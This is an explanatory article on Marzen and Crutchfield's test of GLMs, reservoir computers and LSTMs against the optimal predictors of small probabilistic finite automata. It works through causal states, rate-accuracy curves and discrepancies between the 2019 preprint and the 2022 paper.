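# Marzen and Crutchfield's test of recurrent networks on probabilistic finite automata

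## The automata and their best possible predictor

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so that early symbols can affect later predictions. A finite automaton keeps track of the past more simply, by moving between a few states as it reads. Theorists have long known that a large enough recurrent network can imitate any finite automaton. Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, asked whether networks learn to do so when trained on data. They generated sequences from small random automata, calculated the best possible predictor for each, and measured how far trained networks fell short of it.

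Sarah Marzen is a physicist in the science department that Pitzer, Scripps and Claremont McKenna Colleges share in California. James Crutchfield directs the Complexity Sciences Center at the University of California, Davis, and has worked since the late 1980s on the theory of prediction that the study uses as its benchmark. A preprint under the same title, Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), preceded the published paper. "Revisited" in the title refers to an experiment thirty years earlier in which a very small network did learn an automaton.

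### The experiment of 1989

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a design that Jeffrey Elman had introduced the year before. At each step the network receives the current letter and a copy of its hidden layer from the previous step, and it has to predict the next letter. The strings came from a small grammar, in effect a finite automaton with letters on its arrows. Each of its five letters appears on two arrows with different successors, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters can follow.

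The network had three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings with a mean length of seven letters. It then read 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of which obeyed the grammar. A string counted as accepted if the network had given each letter an activation above 0.3 before that letter arrived. The network accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. It also made no mistakes on strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

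The patterns on the hidden units, sorted by similarity, fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar, so the network had more or less rebuilt the automaton. The match was loose in one respect, since patterns within each group still differed according to the path that had led to the node. It also depended on the network having few hidden units. Networks with more hidden units than the task needs behaved just as well without such a close match, which *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), a longer account of the work, calls "rather the exception than the rule".

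A network with 15 hidden units failed on a second grammar, in which the last letter depended on the first and the letters between gave no hint of what the first had been. An automaton handles this by keeping two copies of the middle section. After 2.4 million letters of training, the network still did not favor the correct ending over the other. It improved only when Cleeremans and colleagues made the odds in the middle section depend slightly on the first letter, and it then got 66.9% of the endings right.

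Marzen and Crutchfield wanted to know whether the network's success in the 1989 test was typical. That test couldn't settle the question because it used only one grammar and checked only which letters the network treated as permissible. The grammar chose between two continuations with equal probability, so one letter was rarely more likely than the other. Measuring how well a network predicts a random source requires automata whose continuations have unequal probabilities, and the best possible score for comparison.

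### States that summarise the past

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a machine with finitely many states that emits one symbol per step. It picks the symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and the state and symbol together determine the next state. "Deterministic" refers only to this last property, which automata theorists call determinism and information theorists call "unifilarity". An observer who knows the current state can therefore track every later state by reading the symbols, which would not be possible if the same symbol could lead from one state to two others.

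Causal states are defined by the process alone. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the transitions between them form the process's epsilon-machine, which is its minimal PDFA, the one that generates the process with the fewest states. Marzen and Crutchfield used only minimal PDFAs, so the states of their automata are the causal states.

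Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states have the deterministic property. Suppose two pasts belong to the same causal state, and the same symbol follows both. If the lengthened pasts gave different odds for some future, the original pasts would have given different odds for that symbol followed by that future, so they would not have belonged to the same causal state.

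They also proved that nothing predicts better. Any predictor works from some summary of the past, and a summary cannot hold more information about the future than the whole past does. The causal state holds exactly as much, because every past in the class gives the same odds. To turn the state into a single guess, one names its likeliest next symbol. The highest accuracy anyone can reach is therefore

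best accuracy = sum over states of (share of time in the state) × (probability of its likeliest symbol).

Causal states are also the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive information. A summary that merged pasts from two causal states would forecast with a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture is more uncertain than its components are on average. Any other summary that predicts equally well must therefore subdivide the causal states, which takes more memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield specified that this holds for predicting futures of every length, and that a coarser summary may be enough for predicting only the next few symbols. In *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the epsilon-machine is still the exact solution for predicting optimally with the least memory.

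### The Even Process

The simplest worked case in the study, the Even Process, has two states. In the preprint's diagram, state A emits 0 with probability 2/3 and stays where it is, or emits 1 with probability 1/3 and moves to B. State B always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so any run of 1s between two 0s has even length, which gives the process its name.

The machine enters B from A one time in three and leaves it after a single step, so in the long run the share of time in B is a third of the share in A. The shares add up to one, which makes them 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. The best guess is 0 in A and 1 in B, and its accuracy is

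3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4.

Only state A emits 0s, which make up 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of all symbols, so always guessing the same symbol is right half the time. Knowing the state raises accuracy by 25 percentage points.

In the text of both versions, A emits the two symbols with equal probability, which contradicts the diagram. With equal odds, the shares become 2/3 and 1/3, the best accuracy is 2/3, and 1s make up 2/3 of the sequence. Always guessing 1 would then be as accurate as the optimal predictor, so the process could not show whether a network's memory improved its guesses. The accuracy axis of the preprint's plot for this process runs up to 0.75, which fits the diagram.

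To find the state, one counts the 1s since the last 0: an even number means A, an odd number B. Marzen and Crutchfield wrote down a network with one hidden unit that does the counting. If x(t) is the symbol just read and h(t) the value of the unit, the rule is

h(t+1) = x(t)(1 − h(t)).

A 0 resets the unit to 0, and a 1 flips it. On the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 it runs as follows, whatever its value at the start:

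| Symbol read | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Best guess for the next symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best guess is the value of h. The first six guesses can be checked against the sequence, and three of them are wrong. All three were made in state A, where even the best possible predictor is wrong a third of the time.

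The rule contains a product, which an ordinary unit does not compute, but a single threshold unit gives the same result if it outputs 1 when x − h − 1/2 is positive and 0 otherwise. That expression is positive only when x is 1 and h is 0, the one case in which the product equals 1. Marzen and Crutchfield add that one node of an LSTM, the gated recurrent network they trained, can do the same with suitable weights.

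A predictor that uses only the last k symbols cannot do this exactly for any k. If its window contains a 0, it can count the 1s since the last 0. If the window is all 1s, it cannot determine whether the run began an odd or an even number of steps ago, and runs of 1s have no maximum length. But the loss in accuracy shrinks quickly with k. With the diagram's probabilities, a lookup table holding the best guess for every window reaches 66.7% accuracy with one or two symbols, 72.2% with three or four, and 74.9% with ten. Its accuracy approaches 75% as the window grows, without reaching it at any finite length.

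### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, proved that recurrent networks of threshold units define the same probability distributions over strings as deterministic probabilistic automata. Converting a network to an automaton is the easy direction, because D units that are each on or off have 2^D configurations, and each configuration can be treated as a state.

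The other direction extends a construction that Marvin Minsky published in 1954. The network has one unit for each pairing of a state with a symbol that leads into it. When a symbol arrives, the recurrent weights send a signal to every pairing that the current state can reach, and the input weights send one to every pairing that involves the new symbol. A unit switches on only if it receives both signals, and exactly one does because the automaton is deterministic. The output weights then give the next-symbol probabilities for that unit's state. The construction needs at most one unit per combination of state and symbol, so eight are enough for any four-state automaton with two symbols.

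The minimum number of units is harder to determine. For an automaton without probabilities, the number needed grows only as the square root of the number of states. Svete and Cotterell showed that this is not enough in general when each state has its own symbol probabilities, because the probabilities of different states can be linearly independent, and the output layer then needs at least one hidden unit per state. Their argument requires an alphabet at least as large as the number of states, so it does not establish this minimum for four-state machines with two symbols. One unit is enough for the two-state Even Process. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* that recurrent networks can also express nondeterministic automata if the networks' numerical precision can grow linearly.

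These theorems prove that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them from a finite sample by making small corrections to random initial weights, and Svete and Cotterell thought it unlikely that trained networks would arrive at their construction. The second grammar of 1989 had already shown how large the gap can be between the weights that exist and the weights that training finds.

There is much less theory about learning, so researchers have mostly relied on experiments. In the largest of this kind, which came after Marzen and Crutchfield's, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) drew 2,100 random automata with up to 16 states and 16 symbols. They trained about 15,000 networks on strings from these automata, some recurrent and some transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They reported in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* that two strong predictors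 of how far a network ended up from its automaton were the typical length of the strings and the automaton's rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which its states' odds vary. For recurrent networks, the coefficient on rank was about six times the coefficient on the number of states. Marzen and Crutchfield's automata use two symbols, which limits their rank to two, so on this evidence they ought to be among the easier ones to learn.

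### Listing the automata

Marzen and Crutchfield took their automata from a complete list described in *Enumerating Finitary Processes* (2010). To build it, Johnson, Crutchfield and colleagues ignored the probabilities and considered only where each arrow leads. They wrote each automaton as a string of numbers that gives, for each state in turn, the destination of its 0-arrow and then its 1-arrow, with −1 for a missing arrow. With A as state 0 and B as state 1, the Even Process is [0, 1, −1, 0]. Their program generates every string in which the first state can reach all the others. It then removes automata in which some state cannot reach another, automata in which two states allow the same sequences, and duplicates that differ only in how the states are named.

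For two symbols, this leaves 3 machines with one state, 7 with two, 78 with three, 1,388 with four, 35,186 with five and 1,132,613 with six. The published paper and the body of the preprint give the number of four-state machines as 1,338, but the preprint's conclusion gives 1,388. The enumeration confirms 1,388, so 1,338 looks like a one-digit error. Both versions also present their figure as the count of all machines with up to four states, which is 1,476.

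Marzen and Crutchfield gave the growth in these numbers as their reason for stopping at four states. Listing the six-state machines took only about 14 seconds on a processor of the time, but training networks of many sizes on each of a million machines would take far longer.

The list omits some valid epsilon-machines, which affects how far the results reach. Johnson and colleagues compared states by their arrows alone. If every state in a machine can emit both symbols, every state allows every sequence, so their program treats the states as one and does not count a machine with several states as minimal. Every machine on the list with more than one state therefore has at least one state whose next symbol is certain, as B's is. The list excludes, for example, a two-state epsilon-machine in which both symbols are always possible but have different odds in each state. Marzen and Crutchfield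 drew random probabilities for the arrows of the listed machines. They then dropped any machine whose optimal predictor makes the same guess at every step, which removed all the one-state machines.

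## The three predictors and the two scores

Marzen and Crutchfield trained three kinds of predictor on the output of each automaton: a generalized linear model (GLM), a reservoir computer and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). All three read the sequence of 0s and 1s and end with the same step, logistic regression:

P(next symbol is 0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of some numbers plus a constant. The guess is 0 if z is positive and 1 if it is negative. The predictors differ in what goes into the sum.

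### From a fixed window to a trained memory

In the GLM, the numbers are the last k symbols themselves:

z = w₁x(t−1) + w₂x(t−2) + … + w_k x(t−k) + w₀.

Training determines the GLM's k + 1 weights. With k running from 1 to 10, the largest GLM has 11 weights. Symbols more than k steps back have no effect on its guesses. A weighted sum is also more limited than a lookup table with an entry for every window. For example, no choice of weights makes it guess 1 exactly when the last two symbols differ. On the Even Process, a weighted sum can still give the same guesses as the best table if its weights alternate in sign and shrink quickly with distance. But logistic regression selects the weights that make the training data most probable, and these may not be the weights that give the most correct guesses.

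The reservoir computer replaces the window with a recurrent network of n nodes, whose values h change with every symbol:

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + v x(t) + b).

The matrix W mixes the old values of the nodes, v brings in the new symbol, b is a list of constants, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Marzen and Crutchfield drew W, v and b at random and never trained them. They only rescaled W to put the network near the "edge of chaos", the boundary between networks in which the effect of an input soon fades and networks in which small differences grow. Reservoirs are thought to have the most memory there. Training sets the n + 1 weights of the sum z = w·h + w₀, so the largest reservoir, with 61 nodes, has 62 trained weights and 3,843 random ones.

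A reservoir can respond to symbols from arbitrarily far back. Marzen and Crutchfield call it more powerful than the GLM because some choice of W reproduces any given GLM, for instance by passing each symbol down a chain of nodes. But a random W is not guaranteed to do this, and a small reservoir may fail to distinguish pasts that a GLM with equally many trained weights can distinguish. In both methods, the numbers in the sum are fixed before training, so the fitting cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum.

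In an LSTM, training sets all the weights. Each node has a memory cell c, an output h and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the node recalculates at every step from the new symbol and the previous outputs of all the nodes. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the equations are:

| Equation | What it does |
|---|---|
| f = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t) + b_f) | Forget gate: the fraction of the old cell value that stays |
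| i = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t) + b_i) | Input gate: the fraction of the new value that enters the cell |
| o = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t) + b_o) | Output gate: the fraction of the cell value that leaves the node |
| c(t+1) = f c(t) + i tanh(W_c x(t) + U_c h(t) + b_c) | The cell adds what stays to what enters |
| h(t+1) = o c(t+1) | The node's output, which goes into z and back to all the nodes |

The cell keeps its value while the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the path carrying this value forward also helps in training, because error signals can travel back along it over many steps without exploding or vanishing. The original LSTM had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues write in *LSTM* (2015) that adding one in 2000 let the network reset its own state and so learn from input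 with no breaks.

The equations also show how a single LSTM node can track the state of the Even Process. If the weights hold the forget gate near 0 and both the output gate and the tanh term near 1, the node reduces to h(t+1) = i. Setting the input gate i to σ(K(x − h − 1/2)) with a large K then makes the node closely follow the threshold rule for that process.

An LSTM with n nodes has four sets of n input weights, n² recurrent weights and n constants, plus n + 1 weights for the final sum. That is 14 weights for one node and about 59,650 for 121 nodes, the largest size in the study. Each network trained on 2,500 symbols, so the largest had about 24 weights per training symbol. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that a plain recurrent network can represent anything an LSTM can. They chose the LSTM because it trains well without much tuning.

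Marzen and Crutchfield's equations differ from the standard LSTM only in omitting the second tanh from the last line, which is usually h = o tanh(c). This tanh keeps the output within bounds. Greff and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found this function and the forget gate to be the most critical parts. Marzen and Crutchfield name the software they used for logistic regression but not for the LSTM, so it is unclear whether the networks they trained also lacked the function.

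### Accuracy and rate

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses. Marzen and Crutchfield measured it on the 2,500 symbols that followed the training half of each sequence. The preprint scores a guess r of the symbol x as δ(r, x), which is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The published paper prints 1 − δ(r, x), which would count errors. This must be a misprint, because the formula for the average on the next line adds up the probabilities of correct guesses.

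The second score comes from the idea that a prediction has to get to whatever acts on it, such as another person or another part of an organism. Sending it takes channel capacity, which can cost energy. So Marzen and Crutchfield also judged each predictor by its rate, the information needed to transmit its predictions. For a trained predictor they measured this as the entropy of its guesses. If it guesses 1 a fraction q of the time,

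rate = H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per guess.

A predictor that always makes the same guess has a rate of zero, and one that guesses 0 and 1 equally often has a rate of one bit, the maximum. The rate doesn't measure the memory, time or energy used to make a prediction, so a one-node LSTM and a 121-node LSTM that make the same guesses have the same rate.

Some combinations of rate and accuracy are impossible for a given process, however good the predictor. The rate-accuracy curve is the boundary:

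R(A) = the minimum of I[past; guess] over all guessing rules with accuracy of at least A.

A guessing rule gives, for each past, the probabilities of guessing 0 and 1. The mutual information I is the number of bits that the guess reveals about the past. I equals the entropy of the guesses if the rule involves no chance, and is lower than this entropy otherwise, because some of the variation in the guesses is then unrelated to the past.

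Marzen and Crutchfield cite a study of the salamander's eye as a precedent for this kind of score. In *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), Palmer, Marre and colleagues recorded 53 cells of a retina that was shown a dark bar moving along a partly predictable path. They calculated the most information any system could have about the bar's future, given how much it had retained about the past, and compared groups of cells with that limit. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which could yield at most 0.097 bits about the future, and it reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that maximum, a wide margin of error. Every cell belonged to at least one group close to the limit, though many groups were not close. Palmer and colleagues measured information about the future, while Marzen and Crutchfield counted correct guesses.

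### Computing the curve

The definition covers rules for infinitely long pasts, which no computer can list. Marzen and Crutchfield had shown in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) that cutting the pasts short works badly even for simple processes. The number of binary pasts doubles with each added symbol, and computers at the time could only handle the matrices for pasts and futures of up to about 16 symbols each. For a version of the Even Process, pasts and futures of about eight symbols were needed to capture 90% of the predictable information. An earlier calculation with pasts of three symbols and futures of two had captured only 27%.

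Causal states remove the difficulty. Two pasts in the same causal state give the same odds for the next symbol, so a rule gains no accuracy by treating them differently. Suppose it does treat them differently, and one replaces its guessing probabilities for each past with their average over the causal state. The accuracy stays the same, and the guess reveals no more about the past than it did before. The minimum is therefore the same if the rule sees only the causal state:

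R(A) = the minimum of I[causal state; guess] over all rules with accuracy of at least A.

For the automata in the study, such a rule consists of at most four numbers, the probabilities of guessing 1 in each state. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities by starting from some overall frequencies of the two guesses and repeating two steps. First, for each state, it makes the probability of a guess proportional to that guess's overall frequency times e^(βp), where p is the probability that the guess is right in that state. Then it recalculates the overall frequencies. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to rate, and each value of β gives one point on the curve.

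The algorithm provably converges to the best rule. No such guarantee exists for the related curve that measures information about the whole future, so in their 2014 work Marzen and Crutchfield ran the calculation from 500 random starting points for each value of β to reduce the risk of a poor solution.

### The curve for the Even Process

With only two states, the curve can be worked out almost by hand. Let the predictor guess 1 with probability a in state A and b in state B. The process spends 3/4 of its time in A, where a guess of 0 is right two times in three, and 1/4 in B, where 1 is always right. The accuracy is

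3/4 × [2/3 × (1 − a) + 1/3 × a] + 1/4 × b = 1/2 + (b − a)/4.

Only the difference between a and b matters for accuracy. The rate is

I = H(q) − 3/4 H(a) − 1/4 H(b), with q = 3a/4 + b/4.

For each accuracy one fixes b − a and looks for the pair with the lowest rate:

| Accuracy | Guesses 1 in state A | Guesses 1 in state B | Lowest rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equally often in both | equally often in both | 0 |
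| 56.25% | 40% | 65% | 0.03 |
| 62.5% | 29% | 79% | 0.14 |
| 68.75% | 17% | 92% | 0.35 |
| 75% | never | always | 0.81 |

The first half of the possible gain in accuracy costs about 0.14 bits, and the last quarter alone costs another 0.46. The bottom row is the optimal predictor, whose guesses reveal the state exactly. Its rate is 0.81 bits because it guesses 1 a quarter of the time, and H(1/4) = 0.81. (A figure caption in the published paper instead gives the optimal predictor's rate as the entropy of the symbols. Here that would be 1 bit, and no predictor could then exceed the optimal rate, as several do in the study's own plot.)

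All the rows between the ends require random guessing, but a trained network always makes the same guess after the same past. Without randomness, the lowest-entropy way to reach 62.5% is to guess 0 throughout state A and 1 after half of the pasts that lead to B. The guesses then have an entropy of H(1/8) = 0.54 bits, nearly four times the 0.14 bits on the curve. The predictors in the study therefore could not have reached the curve between its two ends on this process, whatever their weights.

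### Distance to the curve

Automata differ in how predictable they are, so Marzen and Crutchfield divided each predictor's rate and accuracy by those of the optimal predictor before measuring how far the resulting point lay from the curve. They dropped automata whose optimal predictor always makes the same guess, because its rate is zero and they could not have divided by it.

A small distance means that a predictor is about as accurate as its rate allows, but the predictor can still be inaccurate. Always guessing the more common symbol has a rate of zero and the highest accuracy possible at that rate, so it lies exactly on the curve for every process. On the Even Process, either constant guess has a distance of zero, although its accuracy of 50% is a third below the optimum.

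Distance can even rank a less accurate predictor above a more accurate one. On the Even Process, guessing that the last symbol will repeat is right two times in three, much more often than any constant guess. But it guesses 0 and 1 equally often, so its rate is 1 bit, which is higher than the rate at which the optimal predictor reaches 75% accuracy. Its point therefore lies at least 0.11 from the curve in the scaled units, and the constant guess scores better on distance despite having learned nothing about the sequence.

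Marzen and Crutchfield argue that a predictor with less than the best accuracy may still be useful if its predictions take few bits to send. That is reasonable for the middle of the curve, where a few hundredths of a bit add some accuracy, but it does not apply to a constant guess, which the receiver could make without any message. Palmer and colleagues reported a ratio, the information a group of cells had about the future divided by the most it could have had, so a group that carried no information would have had no defined score. The distance score rates such a predictor as perfect. In their plot for a three-state automaton, Marzen and Crutchfield point out a trained predictor at zero rate that gave the same symbol whatever it had read.

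## What the networks learned, and how the result changed

For the published test, Marzen and Crutchfield drew the probabilities on the arrows from a uniform distribution. Each automaton produced one sequence of 5,000 symbols, the first half for training and the second for testing.

Many of the automata were left out because their optimal predictor has a rate of zero. For example, in an automaton with the same arrows as the Even Process, state A emits 0 with some probability p. If p is below 1/2, the best guess is 1 in both states, so half of all random draws of p lead to exclusion. The published results cover 798 automata.

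Marzen and Crutchfield regularized all three predictors by penalizing large weights, which discourages a model from fitting noise. They tried both common penalties, the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2), and chose the form and strength using a validation set, data kept apart from both training and testing. They did not specify which of the 5,000 symbols they used for validation. Varying the LSTM's learning rate and training algorithm made little difference.

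With 2,500 test symbols, the measured accuracy of a predictor whose true accuracy is 75% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Some predictors therefore scored slightly above the optimum and have a negative shortfall in the results.

### Two small automata

On the Even Process, the LSTMs came close to the optimal predictor in both accuracy and rate. The reservoirs and GLMs had lower accuracy and higher rates, but stayed within about 13% of the optimum. The worst of them did about as well as guessing that the last symbol will repeat, which takes almost no memory and falls 11% short of the optimum. Larger predictors were more accurate, but Marzen and Crutchfield still found the remaining gap surprising because, in theory, one LSTM node is enough for this process.

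Their second example, the Neven Process, has three states. State A moves to B if it emits 1 and to C if it emits 0, and both B and C return to A on the next step. C always emits 0, while B can emit 1. A 1 directly after a 0 can therefore only come from A, so the machine must now be in B. After that, the state is easy to follow because the machine is in A at every second step.

Marzen and Crutchfield wrote down a network for this process too, with one unit for each state:

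h_A(t+1) = 1 − h_A(t), h_B(t+1) = x(t) h_A(t), h_C(t+1) = (1 − x(t)) h_A(t).

The first unit flips at every step, whatever the input. If the network starts out of phase with the machine, it stays out of phase forever, whereas the network for the Even Process corrects itself at the next 0. These equations track the state only from the right starting point. A trained network must find the state from the data, which is harder.

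None of the trained predictors got above about 97% of the optimal accuracy on the Neven Process, and the worst fell about 15% short. Almost all of them had higher rates than the optimal predictor. One exception was the constant predictor, which had a rate of zero.

### From most accurate to least accurate

The preprint and the published paper give opposite rankings for the LSTM:

| Measure | LSTM | Reservoir | GLM |
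|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, 1,755 automata: mean accuracy shortfall | 3.9% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 2019: worst shortfall at the best size | 4.6% | 9.7% | 27.3% |
| 2022, 798 automata: mean accuracy shortfall | 21.5% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 2022: worst shortfall at the best size | 50% | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| 2022: mean distance to the curve | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

For the "worst shortfall" rows, Marzen and Crutchfield took each predictor's best-performing size on each automaton, then chose the automaton on which that size did worst. In 2019 the LSTM was the most accurate predictor, marginally on average and clearly in the worst case. In 2022 it was by far the least accurate on both measures, but it stayed closest to the rate-accuracy curve.

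In 2022, the LSTM's worst shortfall was 50%, meaning it reached half the optimal accuracy. Since the optimum cannot exceed 100%, the LSTM was right at most half the time. Always guessing the more common symbol is right at least half the time, so on at least one automaton, no LSTM of any size beat a constant guess.

The two versions did not use the same set of automata. The preprint used 1,755, which is more than the number of machines with up to four states on the list, so some machines must have appeared more than once with different probabilities. A different sample could easily change the worst cases, but it probably doesn't explain why the LSTM's mean shortfall grew more than fivefold while the other two means fell.

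Marzen and Crutchfield say the 2022 test was in the "small-data limit". They also report the regularization and the validation set, neither of which they mention in the preprint. They do not compare the new figures with the old ones or explain why the ranking changed. Regularization normally reduces overfitting, so its use makes the LSTM's decline harder to explain.

Several passages in the published paper fit only the 2019 figures. One repeats that "LSTMs outperform RCs, which outperform GLMs", where RCs are reservoir computers. Two others give the average shortfall as about 5%, which is close to the average of the three 2019 means (4.8%) but not of the 2022 means (9.2%). The old worst cases of 4.6%, 9.7% and 27.3% also reappear, under the same name as the new ones and one paragraph before them. A figure caption says LSTMs tend to have "far higher predictive accuracies" than the others,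 though with a greater chance of large errors.

The published paper's abstract gives the new result, that LSTMs do best on distance but not on accuracy. But the publication page of Crutchfield's group shows Marzen and Crutchfield's 2019 abstract, which ranks the LSTM first, above the citation for the 2022 article. Anyone who reads only that page will see the ranking that the article reversed.

In a later test by the same group, LSTMs again beat reservoirs, this time on much larger automata (Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2023, *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*). This result does not support the idea that LSTMs have a general weakness.

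### Overfitting or constant guesses

Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the LSTM's low accuracy to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. The largest LSTM had 24 weights per training symbol, which is enough to overfit. But they also report that adding nodes tended to make LSTMs more accurate, whereas overfitting would usually make larger networks less accurate. Direct evidence of overfitting would be high accuracy on the training half of the data and low accuracy on the test half, but they give no accuracies for the training half.

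Overfitting also doesn't explain why the LSTMs were so close to the curve. A network that has learned noise should still vary its guesses. On the Even Process, a predictor with a shortfall of 21.5% and the same rate as the optimal predictor would lie about 0.2 from the curve in scaled units, but the LSTMs' mean distance was 0.008.

LSTMs that ended up guessing the same symbol all or nearly all the time would have low accuracy but a small distance, because always guessing the more common symbol has a distance of zero. This explanation is an inference from the published averages. Marzen and Crutchfield leave the mechanism to future research and do not count how many networks behaved this way.

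The shape of the curve supports the inference. A trained network guesses without randomness, so it can lie exactly on the curve only at the ends, where it either predicts optimally or always makes the same guess. Between the ends it doesn't come especially close, at least on the Even Process, where a trained network that reaches 62.5% accuracy at the lowest possible rate is still more than 0.1 from the curve.

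The size of the LSTM's shortfall is about right as well. With the arrows of the Even Process and p above 1/2, the optimal accuracy is 1/(2 − p), and the best constant guess falls short of it by

1 − max(p, 2 − 2p).

This averages 17% over random values of p. The same calculation gives 31% for the Golden Mean Process, another two-state automaton, in which a 1 always follows a 0. The LSTMs' mean of 21.5% lies between the two.

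That agreement is also a problem, because if constant guesses lower accuracy by around 20% or 30%, most of the LSTMs must have collapsed to constant guessing for the mean to be 21.5%. None did on the Even Process, since every predictor had at least the optimal rate. Widespread collapse also conflicts with the caption about "far higher" accuracies, unless the caption is also left over from 2019.

Regularization could in principle have caused a collapse, because a strong enough penalty shrinks the weights on the network's outputs to zero. Only the constant then remains in the final sum, so the guess never changes. But the validation set should have ruled out a penalty that strong wherever a weaker one predicted better. An error in calculating or reporting the LSTM accuracies is also possible, given the many old figures still in the text.

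The individual networks' guesses would settle most of this, but Marzen and Crutchfield offer their data only on request, and no replication seems to have been published. Borenstein and colleagues ran the closest independent test, but they always used 20,000 training strings per automaton, so their results cannot show whether LSTMs do badly when data are scarce.

### Which automata were hard to predict

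Marzen and Crutchfield tried to explain the shortfalls by two properties of the automata. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known:

entropy rate = sum over states of (share of time in the state) × H(probability of a 1 in that state).

The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the average information needed to specify the current state. It measures how much memory the process has. For the Even Process with the diagram's probabilities, the entropy rate is 3/4 × H(1/3) = 0.69 bits and the statistical complexity is H(1/4) = 0.81 bits.

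They expected both measures to make prediction harder, and fitted a linear regression of each predictor's shortfall at its best size on them. The measures accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the shortfall, with an R-squared of 0.189 for LSTMs, 0.134 for reservoirs and 0.132 for GLMs. The preprint's regression did little better, with values between 0.09 and 0.24.

All three predictors tended to have larger shortfalls when statistical complexity was higher. Reservoirs and GLMs also tended to have larger shortfalls when the entropy rate was higher, but LSTMs did not, which surprised Marzen and Crutchfield. They conclude that the LSTM's accuracy has little to do with either measure, although the R-squared for LSTMs is the highest of the three.

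There is good reason to expect only a weak link with entropy rate. Marzen and Crutchfield give the example of a coin with a bias close to 1/2, for which the better guess is hard to identify. But guessing wrongly about the bias of such a coin barely reduces accuracy. If it lands heads 51% of the time, always guessing tails is right 49% of the time, which is only about 4% fewer correct guesses than always guessing heads. Borenstein and colleagues found that errors tended to be smaller on more random automata, and that this pattern was stronger for transformers than for recurrent networks. They suggest that a truly random source is trivial to imitate, while one with more hidden structure is harder to learn. Their error measure compares whole probability distributions over strings, so it differs from a shortfall in correct guesses.

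If many LSTMs did collapse to constant guesses, their shortfall would depend on how far the optimal predictor beats the best constant guess, which neither entropy rate nor statistical complexity measures. On the arrows of the Even Process, for example, this gap is zero at p = 1/2 and a third at p = 2/3, while the entropy rate is almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.69 bits.

### Does inferring the automaton need less data?

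Marzen and Crutchfield conclude more broadly that methods that look for causal states can outperform trained networks. They base this on Bayesian structural inference (BSI), which picks the most probable automaton from a list of candidates. According to them, BSI finds the right automaton "essentially 100% of the time" with orders of magnitude less data than the networks had. They did not run BSI on their own sequences, so for this claim they rely on the paper that introduced the method, Strelioff and Crutchfield's *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013).

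BSI follows the data through each candidate automaton, once for each possible starting state. If the automaton has no arrow for the next symbol, that starting state is ruled out. Otherwise BSI counts how often each state emitted 0 and 1. A state that can emit both, and emitted them n₀ and n₁ times, contributes the factor

n₀! n₁! / (n₀ + n₁ + 1)!,

which is the probability of those emissions averaged over all possible biases of the state. The product of these factors, averaged over starting states, is the support that the data give to the candidate.

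The Even Process can produce the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0 only if it starts in state A, because state B never emits 0. From that start, A emits two 0s and one 1, which gives 2! 1!/4! = 1/12, and averaging over the two starting states gives 1/24. An automaton with a single state, in effect a biased coin, gives 2! 2!/5! = 1/30. The data slightly favor the Even Process, but Strelioff and Crutchfield's prior makes an automaton about 55 times less probable for each additional state, so the coin remains much more probable until more symbols arrive.

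They tested the method on three processes, with one sequence of 131,072 symbols for each, and looked at how the answer changed as BSI read more of it. The candidates were 36,660 automata with up to five states:

| Process | Automaton on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Even Process | Yes, two states | Most probable from 32 symbols on, with a probability of 94% |
| Golden Mean Process | Yes, two states | Most probable from 64 symbols on, with a probability of 79%, and 99.7% at 128 |
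| Simple Nonunifilar Source | No, it has infinitely many causal states | No clear winner; the leading candidate had a probability of about 9% at full length |

The networks trained on 2,500 symbols, 78 times as many as BSI required for the Even Process and 39 times as many as it required for the Golden Mean Process. These ratios come close to "orders of magnitude", but they are for only two sequences, both from two-state automata. Four-state automata make up 94% of the list that Marzen and Crutchfield drew from. For larger automata, Strelioff and Crutchfield wrote that their settings allowed inference "with only a few thousand symbols", which is about as much data as the networks had.

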